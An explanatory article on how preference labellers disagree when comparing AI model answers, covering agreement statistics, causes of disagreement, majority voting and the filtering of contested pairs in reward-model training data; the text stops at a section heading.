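# When preference labellers disagree: majority vote, senior review and the labels that train reward models

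## What happens when two labellers prefer different answers?

Preference labellers compare two answers that an AI model has written to the same prompt and record which one is better. The prompt and its two answers are called a preference pair. Developers of chat assistants collect tens of thousands of these pairs because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People also find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

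Labellers often disagree. When the first people to judge a pair of answers prefer different ones, the pair is contested, and the team must decide what to record in its training data. It can count votes, ask someone more senior, or use another method, and its choice affects how the finished assistant behaves.

### From one pair to a trained assistant

Labellers can disagree over the length of an answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the public dataset MultiPref, in which a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer goes through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person.

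A labeller sees the two answers side by side and picks one, usually on a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Most of the detail about how strongly the labeller preferred it is discarded before training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) let labellers express the strength of their preference, but dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight. Each remaining comparison consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. A single recorded winner like this is called a hard label.

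The pairs are then used to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts how much people will like it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI took a language model that had already learned from example answers written by people, removed its last layer, which picks the next word, and trained the model to output a single number instead. Labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs, so one person's preferences could enter the data dozens of times through a single ranking.

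Labellers take no part in the last step. The assistant writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from moving too far from its original behaviour. If labellers mostly picked the long necklace answer and others like it, the assistant will tend to write long answers to users who had no say in the labels.

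The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things from paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Here $P(A \text{ beats } B)$ is the predicted probability that a labeller who sees both answers will prefer A. The reward model's scores for the two answers are $r_A$ and $r_B$, and $\exp$ is the exponential function, the number 2.718... raised to the power in the brackets. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both does not change the probability. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two.

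Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is $-\log P(\text{chosen beats rejected})$. If A scores two points higher than B, the loss is 0.13 when the labeller chose A and 2.13 when the labeller chose B. In the second case, training shifts the scores strongly in B's favour.

The formula doesn't require labellers to agree. If three in four prefer A, a reward gap of about 1.1 represents that split. But the reward model can learn the split only if someone recorded it, and a hard label discards it.

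### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs on which two labellers make the same choice. This raw agreement flatters labellers whenever one choice is much more common than the other, since two people who never read the answers would still coincide much of the time. Chance-corrected measures take that into account. The best known, Cohen's kappa, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

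where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement one would expect if each labeller chose at random but kept their own overall leaning towards A or B. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to larger groups.

Imagine 100 pairs in which A always comes from a much stronger model, so that both labellers nearly always choose it:

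| | Labeller 2 chooses A | Labeller 2 chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 chooses A | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Labeller 1 chooses B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 90%, slightly below the 90.5% expected by chance (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. In all ten pairs where one labeller preferred B, the other preferred A, so a team could not use these labels to learn when the weaker model does better.

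Two annotators can agree on almost every item and still do no better than chance. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how assistants use what they remember about a user, reports one check on which two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time. Chance would have produced 97.77%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.010. On another check in the same study, the annotators agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985, because the verdicts divided about evenly and chance would have produced only around 50%. The same effect occurs with AI judges. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI models agreed 84.3% of the time on whether answers stuck to their sources, but 86% of the answers fell into a single category, which lowered kappa.

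Kappa is easier to estimate for ordinary preference pairs, where A and B are just two positions on a screen. Labellers pick each about half the time, so chance agreement is near 50%. Subtracting 50 from the raw percentage agreement and doubling the result gives the approximate kappa as a percentage, so raw agreement of 73% is a kappa of about 0.46.

Researchers who record the strength of a preference often use a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" far more heavily than one between two mild preferences. Its values are not interchangeable with those of an unweighted kappa.

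### How often labellers disagree

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets whose creators had released only the combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labellers each, and HelpSteer2, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has about 12,000 pairs with three to five labellers each. Labellers' preferences diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The weighted kappas were 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which is only "fair" agreement by the usual rule of thumb.

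Four labellers can be paired in six ways, and any of those pairs may disagree, so 39% overstates how often two labellers picked at random would differ. But the count also leaves out pairs of answers on which every labeller saw a tie or only a slight difference, so it misses a good deal of mild disagreement. The two datasets also differ in method, because HelpSteer2's labellers scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and Zhang and colleagues worked out the preference from the gap. The disagreement may be more worrying on the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs where each answer had at least one labeller who thought it significantly better. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to differences in taste or vague prompts, not carelessness.

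Experts also disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, a February 2026 paper on AI-written research reports, three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428. All three agreed on only 57.8% of the pairs, so a majority vote overruled one expert on the other 42%. Kappa was highest on law and regulation (0.503) and lowest on the arts (0.348).

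The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model that learns from these labels. That ceiling seems too low if the model is tested against the majority's choice. If 80% of experts preferred one answer in each pair, two experts would agree only 68% of the time, but a model that always chose the preferred answer would match the majority of three experts about 90% of the time.

Early papers reported similar figures. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Bai and colleagues reported about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, though they suspected that their sample of about 320 comparisons was poor. OpenAI had screened its labellers, given them detailed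 instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room, while Anthropic largely let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. That may explain some of the gap, though the two papers measured slightly different things.

Agreement also depends on how difficult the comparison is. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. On comparisons they had discussed, they agreed about 95% of the time.

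Some of the inconsistency comes from individual labellers changing their answers. When *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons with the same ten people after three days, they chose the same side 68% of the time. This was a small test on an unusual task, personalised answers, but it is relevant to how much any one vote should count. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many labels record no real preference, in which case a better way of combining votes could not recover one.

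### Five things to do with a contested pair

A team has roughly five options:

1. It can keep one label, as Ouyang and colleagues did for most of their comparisons to save money, in which case the disagreement usually never comes to light.
2. It can take a majority vote, recording the answer that most of several independent labellers chose.
3. It can escalate the pair to a senior reviewer, who has the authority to set the final label, or to a panel that discusses it and gives a reasoned decision.
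4. It can discard the pair, on the view that a label nobody can be confident about will only add noise.
5. It can keep all the votes, training either on each one separately or on a soft label, the share of labellers who preferred each answer.

According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, teams commonly train on the majority label and filter out or give less weight to the items with the most disagreement.

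Discarding disagreements raises the agreement statistics even though no labeller has changed their mind. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected three to five votes per pair on a scale from −3 to +3, and the raw votes had a weighted kappa of 0.489. They then kept only the three most similar votes on each pair and removed the 10% of pairs where even those three lay far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing the pairs whose average rounded to zero, 22% of the samples, raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs. Anyone who saw only the last figure would overestimate how much the labellers had agreed.

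Cost is much of the reason teams settle for fewer votes per pair. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a labelling company costs around $500,000. On a fixed budget, a team that collects three votes on every pair can label about a third as many pairs as it could with one vote each.

### What the leading laboratories publish

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic both published agreement rates. Their recent system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, give much less detail. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has one paragraph on crowd workers. It lists "preference selection" among their tasks and covers their pay and working conditions, but includes no agreement rate and no rule for pairs of answers on which labellers disagree. OpenAI's description of the data behind GPT-5.6 mentions information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate".

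Google is about as brief. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists "human-preference data" among the data used in the later stages of training, and Google (2026) used the same phrase in a July summary of Gemini's training data for the European Union. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a yearly scoring of AI developers, gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data. Developers averaged 40 out of 100 overall in 2025, down from the year before, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The large laboratories ranked in the middle, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that they want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

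Developers of open models disclose little more about this. Lambert considers preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data and the methods they used to collect it. For the latest systems, even the proportion of labels that come from humans rather than other AI models is unknown. Outsiders can study MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in detail, but they cannot tell whether the labellers for today's leading assistants disagreed more often than the labellers for those datasets, or who made the final decision when they did.

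## Why do labellers disagree about the same pair?

Two labellers may disagree about a pair because one of them made a mistake, because the prompt or the guidelines allow two readings, because their tastes or values differ, or because one of them had no settled preference. In every case, the record shows the same thing, one vote for A and one for B.

Mistakes are the simplest cause of disagreement. A user in HelpSteer2 asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, which is a number whose powers produce every member of the group. One answer recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers, not generators. A labeller who half remembers the sieve from school could easily prefer that answer by mistake.

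Another HelpSteer2 user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer introduced itself, in character, as a robust and scalable server. The other printed a database's command prompt. Each answer fits one reading of the request. Labelling guidelines can be ambiguous too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that when labellers are asked to choose the more "helpful" answer, one may take that to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

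One MultiPref request is for a refried beans recipe in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", and labellers choose between the two answers by taste. Values matter more when another MultiPref user asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer lists some while the other says there are none.

As an example of the last cause, suppose a user types "Hello" and a labeller must choose between "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and "Hello! What can I do for you?" The labeller will pick one but might pick the other tomorrow.

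### Ten reasons for a split

The most detailed catalogue of causes comes from Zhang and colleagues. They drew up their categories from 100 randomly chosen contested pairs in each dataset. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each to see whether they could apply the categories consistently. The ten categories fall into four classes:

| Class | Category | What divides the labellers | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
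|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | The answers follow different valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is more pleasing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies holding back | 16% | 0% |
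| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether the assistant should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | One answer does as asked and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Two different ways of declining | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Errors | False, broken or nonsensical content in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to 161% and 162% because one pair can belong to several categories. A long answer with headings and a short one without them differ in both verbosity and format, and either difference could have divided the labellers. On average, each contested pair had about 1.6 causes.

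The overlap also makes the categories harder to apply. Counting a match only when two of the three authors chose exactly the same set of causes for a pair, their kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. So the categories are usable, but the percentages are rough. Even with a hundred pairs, a share of 14% has a margin of error of about seven points.

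The mix of reasons for disagreement depends heavily on the prompts. MultiPref took some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why disputes over safety and refusal style appear there and not in HelpSteer2. A team collecting preferences about code would probably find a different mix.

The "errors" in the last row are errors in the answers. Labellers split over them because some miss the error or because they disagree about how much it matters. The taxonomy has no category for a labeller who was tired or clicked the wrong button. This omission matters because two answers nearly always differ in length or layout, so a researcher looking for the cause of a careless vote will usually find a difference that seems to explain it. The table is therefore good evidence that labellers often had something reasonable to disagree about, but weaker evidence that they disagreed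 for that reason rather than out of carelessness.

### Telling mistakes from legitimate differences

One way to find out why labellers disagree is to ask them. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online comments, reviewed their disagreements and sorted them. Some were errors, and some were subjective, usually because two people had interpreted a comment differently. Others were "orthogonal", meaning that the annotators had chosen different labels but accepted that both were correct. The annotators had originally given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected the errors and set aside the orthogonal cases, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Errors accounted for between 2% and 21% of comments.

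Two different toxicity labels can both be true of the same comment, but "A is better" and "B is better" can't both be true of the same pair. The closest equivalent for preferences is a pair in which both answers are fine. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by removing the forced choice. Three of their 20 Malaysian participants judged each prompt, and each could accept any number of the three answers shown. More than one answer won majority approval on 79% of the 107 prompts. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

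The 79% figure suggests that a forced choice will often make people rank answers they would have been happy to accept. It is not by itself evidence that different communities favoured different answers. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one majority-approved answer. Some of the participants' written explanations do suggest that communities favoured different answers.

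Patterns of disagreement across a whole dataset can also help distinguish real ambiguity from carelessness. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examines political text in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, that annotators had marked as positive, negative or neutral. The most common confusion was always between negative and neutral, because Setswana speakers often criticise indirectly, in sentences that could pass for statements of fact. But agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 to 0.60 over the project, and in the later batches confusion rose between all the labels. The paper attributes that decline to annotators working mechanically and at different times from one another. Real ambiguity tends to cause disagreement on particular kinds of item, while carelessness causes it on all kinds, including easy ones. For preference labels, the warning sign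 of carelessness would be a rise in splits on pairs where one answer is plainly better.

Managers who skip this step can treat workers unfairly. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They cite evidence that managers often treat all low agreement as error and respond by rejecting large amounts of work without paying for it. If the instructions were vague, this punishes the workers and leaves the instructions unchanged.

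High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can all misread an instruction in the same way. If every labeller takes "helpful" to mean "long", for example, agreement will be high.

### Asking the same person twice

If two labellers keep giving opposite answers when shown the same pair repeatedly, they probably disagree about it. If one labeller's own answer keeps changing, that labeller may not have a stable view. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends measuring how consistently labellers agree with themselves, known as test–retest consistency, as well as how much they agree with each other. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which only 56 reported test–retest consistency.

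*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is a rare exception for preference pairs. In its three-day retest of ten people, which hid their earlier choices from them, the results depended on how strongly they had felt at first:

| First judgement | Same side three days later | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The test was too small to establish that weak preferences are less stable, though that would be unsurprising. If strength made no difference, a gap this wide would still appear about one time in six. The researchers still dropped the "slightly better" judgements from their modelling, much as Anthropic had dropped the weakest preferences in 2022. That left 291 of the 673 comparisons in which a participant had preferred one side.

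A labeller who favours one answer 80% of the time will repeat an earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and two such labellers with identical tastes will agree just as often. That is within the range that OpenAI and Anthropic reported for agreement between different people. So inconsistency could, in principle, account for much of the disagreement in preference data without any difference in taste.

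It probably doesn't account for that much in practice. Labellers who agree with one another 77% of the time, as one of OpenAI's groups did, must agree with themselves about that often or more, so they were more consistent than these ten people. But the ten were judging answers to their own questions, so they had better grounds for a firm opinion than a labeller who must guess what a stranger wanted.

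People seem to find it harder to decide which of two answers they like than to judge how similar the answers are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators' similarity ratings were highly stable when they rated the same pair again after a long delay with the order reversed.

### Preferences that people make up on the spot

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels record no real preference, an argument they draw from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions bore little relation to their earlier answers to the same questions. Many people seemed to have answered without having an opinion, and later researchers suggested that such people want to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes.

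A person with a constructed preference weighs real considerations, but forms the judgement when asked, from whatever comes to mind, and may form a different one next week. That is why people respond differently to a treatment with a 90% survival rate and one with a 10% mortality rate. They also sometimes choose A over B and then give B the higher score.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbots' answers. They found 44 cases where someone had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive. They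 classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four more looked like confusion or inattention, such as a 47 for an answer that only repeated the prompt, and one looked like a real but half-formed view.

These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general, since the authors chose the 44 cases because their scores were inconsistent. The classification also depends on the authors' judgement of what people could plausibly care about. They classed every inconsistent score on a greeting or similar pleasantry as a non-attitude, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about it. PRISM's scores also rate one answer at a time, so someone who is generous one day and harsh another will score inconsistently, but might still pick the same winner from a pair on both days. The authors accept that comparing two concrete answers is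 sometimes a more direct task, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are mainly concerned with questions of value, harm and tone.

In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words. Across three sets of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The authors take this to mean that inconsistency makes labels more permissive. The scale may explain some of the link between inconsistency and lower scores, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little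 room to be inconsistent.

Reward models can already handle some of this disagreement. If a labeller picks A three times out of four, the Bradley–Terry formula can treat that as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often reasonable for constructed preferences, but they object to it for non-attitudes and for choices that follow the wording or order of the answers. The objection about wording and order seems stronger. Random labels waste money, but over enough pairs they bring the two answers' scores closer together, which is about right if nobody minds which answer wins. If labellers systematically favour whichever answer sounds more technical, the reward model will learn to favour it too, and collecting more labels will only make it more confident.

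Inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistency. In the study, it persisted among labellers who passed attention checks, and it varied with the type of content. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of it, so a team can't fix the problem by recruiting for those traits. Whether removing inconsistent labellers produces a better reward model is still an open question.

### The pair, the people or the question

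If people form preferences as they answer, the way a team asks should affect which pairs they disagree on. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 students on a graduate computing course and 720 pairs from Anthropic's public data. Each pair went to two students, who each judged it twice at different times, once by scoring each answer separately from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the two. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

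The format made little difference to how much the students agreed overall. The weighted kappa for which answer was better was 0.38 when the researchers inferred the preference from separate scores and 0.40 when the students compared the answers directly. But the students disagreed about different items in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous when the two students' judgements were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the two formats' ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual item. When they replaced the students with small language models, the overlap with the humans' ambiguous items fell below 0.07.

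This is good evidence that few pairs are divisive under all conditions, but weaker evidence that the format causes the disagreement. The overlap of 0.25 is low, though still above the 0.11 or so expected by chance. More importantly, no student did the same task twice. Students gave the same verdict (A, B or neither) in both formats only 60% of the time, and some of those changes would surely have occurred without a change of format. With two votes per item, ordinary inconsistency could move many items in and out of the ambiguous set. Separating the effect of the format from the labellers' own variability would take a third round that repeated one of the formats.

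Either way, a single split between two labellers is a poor guide to whether a pair is truly divisive.

### Working out the cause

A team therefore needs evidence beyond the votes, such as a labeller's reason, a repeat judgement or a pattern across similar pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items would help. Swapping the order of the answers on the second showing would also reveal labellers who favour one side of the screen.

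Harvey and colleagues distinguish instructions that are too vague to settle a label from items that contain too little information to settle it. For preference pairs, this is the difference between vague guidelines and a vague prompt. A better rule fixes vague guidelines, but it can't reveal what the PostgreSQL user meant. At most, it can specify how labellers should treat such prompts, for example by preferring an answer that asks the user for clarification.

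They also recommend better instructions when the disagreement is subjective. Such instructions will raise agreement by telling labellers whose taste to follow, but the people who preferred the other answer will still prefer it. A developer may need such a rule for refusals, where it wants the assistant to behave consistently. The case is much weaker for the length of an answer about necklaces. Recording a single winner there has a drawback, because the standard reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested favoured one answer about as firmly on contested pairs as on agreed ones.

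The table below divides mistakes and double readings into two types each, because the types have different remedies. A pair with several causes of disagreement may need more than one row, and it makes sense to rule out slips before attributing a disagreement to taste.

| Cause | Sign that reveals it | What fits |
|---|---|---|
| A labeller slipped or didn't read carefully | The labeller changes the label on a second look; splits appear even on easy pairs | More votes |
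| An answer contains an error that most labellers can't spot | People who know the subject agree with one another and can point to the error | An expert |
| The guidelines allow two readings | Labellers cite the same instruction for opposite choices; the split recurs on similar pairs | A new rule |
| The prompt allows two readings | Each choice is right on that labeller's reading of the request | No resolution, unless a rule covers unclear prompts |
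| Tastes or values differ | Labellers repeat their own choices and lean the same way on similar pairs | No resolution: keep the split, or set a rule where the assistant must behave consistently |
| A labeller has no settled preference | The same person switches when the pair returns, or when the order or wording changes | No resolution: give the label less weight or drop it, and ask a clearer question |

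## When does a majority vote find the right label?

Majority voting is best at correcting slips, provided that labellers judge each pair without seeing one another's choices. If one of three labellers misreads an answer, the other two probably won't make the same mistake and will outvote the first. Nobody needs special authority or has to justify a choice, and anyone who counts the same votes gets the same label. Voting requires only extra votes, whereas escalation also takes up a senior reviewer's time. Majority rule is also fair in that it treats all voters alike and both options alike. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only way of choosing between two options that does this and lets a single changed vote break a tie.

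In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how much a vote improves on one person's judgement. Suppose each labeller picks the right answer with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, so that one labeller's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. Three labellers produce the right label if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If each labeller is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right with probability 0.343 + 0.441, or 78.4%. A majority of five is right 83.7% of the time, and a majority of nine 90.1%. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a larger odd-sized panel is more reliable whenever $p$ is above one half, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

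By the same arithmetic, adding votes makes the majority less accurate when labellers are usually wrong. If one answer contains a persuasive falsehood that only 40% of labellers recognize, a three-person vote finds the right label 35.2% of the time and a five-person vote only 31.7%. Two extra votes change the result only when the existing majority leads by one vote and both new votes go against it. When labellers are right less than half the time, this is more likely to overturn a correct majority than a wrong one.

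All this assumes that one answer is right whatever the voters think. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this the theorems' central philosophical commitment and notes that judgements of taste may not satisfy it. A team can avoid this problem by defining the right label as the one most people in its pool of labellers would choose. A randomly chosen labeller is then right more than half the time by definition. But the vote then measures popularity, and a small vote measures it poorly when opinion is close. If the pool splits 55 to 45, three votes find the more popular answer 57% of the time, and finding it 95% of the time takes about 270.

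### Errors that labellers share

Labellers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. *Jury Theorems* lists causes such as shared evidence, shared ways of thinking and shared conditions like noise or heat. Labellers read the same two answers, follow the same guidelines and have often had the same training, so a false claim stated confidently can mislead many of them at once.

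*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives an idea of how well people spot such falsehoods. The researchers planted one to three factual errors, such as wrong names or dates, in one of two similar long answers. Three human annotators picked the answer without the planted errors 76.8% of the time on average, excluding ties, which made up 18% of the judgements.

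How much a vote would improve on a single labeller's accuracy depends on how the errors are spread across pairs. In the table below, which uses invented figures, a single labeller is right about 77% of the time in both columns. In the first column, every pair is equally hard. In the second, labellers are right 95% of the time on two thirds of the pairs and 40% of the time on the rest.

| Votes per pair | Every pair equally hard | One pair in three misleading |
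|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 3 | 86% | 78% |
| 5 | 91% | 77% |
| 9 | 96% | 76% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 67% |

In the second column, extra votes correct the few errors on easy pairs but make the majority more likely to be wrong on misleading pairs. A team that knew only its labellers' average accuracy couldn't tell which column described its data.

*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on how groups solve problems reliably, proves that with unlimited votes the majority is wrong exactly as often as shared circumstances push individual accuracy below one half. Shared influences that merely make labellers less reliable, without pushing them below that line, only slow the vote's progress towards the right answer. The paper also gives a formula for how many independent voters a panel is worth:

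$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labellers and $\gamma$ is the correlation between any two labellers' errors. In the table's second column $\gamma$ is about 0.38, so three labellers are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than 2.7. These figures measure how steady the share of votes is, but a steady majority can still choose the wrong label.

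Sometimes it is better to remove the pairs that labellers can't judge. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) filtered out prompts containing programming code because its annotators lacked the expertise to judge the answers. The request for a generator of a multiplicative group still got through, and adding more labellers who only half remember the Sieve of Eratosthenes would not make the majority vote on it more reliable.

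### Ties, extra labellers and thresholds

Teams usually choose an odd number of labellers so that a forced choice can't end in a tie. Adding a fourth labeller to a panel of three doesn't improve accuracy if the team settles ties by tossing a coin. Four independent labellers who are each right 70% of the time produce the right label 78.4% of the time, the same as three. An advantage of MultiPref's panels of four is that they can reveal an even split.

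Ties can also arise when labellers decline to choose. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could answer "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge", and they considered length, fluency and formatting only when the answers were otherwise tied. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), which used ten annotators per item, counts each neutral response as half a vote for each side. This keeps the leading side in front but moves its share of the vote towards 50%.

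The rule for breaking ties can bias the labels. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) has language models vote on how to classify texts and breaks ties alphabetically. On preference pairs, this rule would give every tie to answer A, which would favour the newer model if A always came from that model.

If the first two labellers agree, a third can't change the majority, so a team can collect a third vote only when the first two differ. Two independent labellers who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of pairs, so the team would need an average of 2.42 votes per pair instead of 3 and would get the same final labels. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a more general version for images, which collects labels until confidence in the combined label passes a threshold. A cap on the number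 of labels per image keeps the hardest images from using up the budget.

HelpSteer2 used a similar rule with scores instead of votes. If the first three annotators' helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points on the five-point scale, two more annotators rated the sample. Samples had 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that about one in five needed the extra two. As in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues then kept the three closest annotations and removed about 10% of samples. Here, they removed samples where the remaining helpfulness scores for either answer still differed by more than 2 points. Together with their vendor's quality checks, these steps excluded about half of all annotations.

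Keeping the closest three scores suppresses dissent more than a majority vote does. Suppose three annotators score an answer 1, 2 and 5, and two extra annotators score it 2 and 5. The closest three scores are 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.7, although all five average 3.0. Two people thought the answer was excellent, but their scores are missing from the final data. The vendor also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the others. This removes careless workers, but it can also remove a careful one who knows something the others don't.

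The strictest rules require near-unanimity from a large panel. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) had 9 to 19 people judge each pair of images and trained its preference model on pairs with more than 95% confidence, though the paper also mentions a 90% agreement threshold. If confidence means the share of votes, 95% requires unanimity even from 19 people, because 18 out of 19 is 94.7%. To qualify, annotators had to match professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The dataset also includes choices that users of the image generator Midjourney made for themselves, without a panel vote.

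### What discarding contested pairs removes

Discarding pairs on which labellers still disagree makes the remaining labels more accurate. In the example with one misleading pair in three, keeping only the pairs on which all three labellers agree raises accuracy from 78% to 89% and discards about a third of the pairs. But this filter keeps any wrong label that all three labellers chose. They agree on 28% of the misleading pairs, and 77% of those have the wrong label.

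*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) supports filtering on the basis of a simulation. In between 10% and 80% of the simulated pairs, the researchers replaced the original probability of preferring one answer with a value between 40% and 60%. They tested the trained reward models on uncontaminated pairs. The simulation is a fair model of careless labelling but a poor one of divided opinion, because the researchers overwrote each altered pair's original preference. When people split evenly over how long an answer about necklaces should be, the even split is correct information and there is no other preference to recover.

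Most disagreements involve style or unclear prompts, so discarding contested pairs removes a disproportionate number of the cases where these matter. It also removes factual errors that only some labellers noticed. The remaining pairs mostly have clear winners, with few examples of answers that deserve similar scores. If the team doesn't publish the discarded pairs, outside researchers can't study them either. HelpSteer2's original public release left out the pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them before studying them.

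### Weighting labellers by reliability

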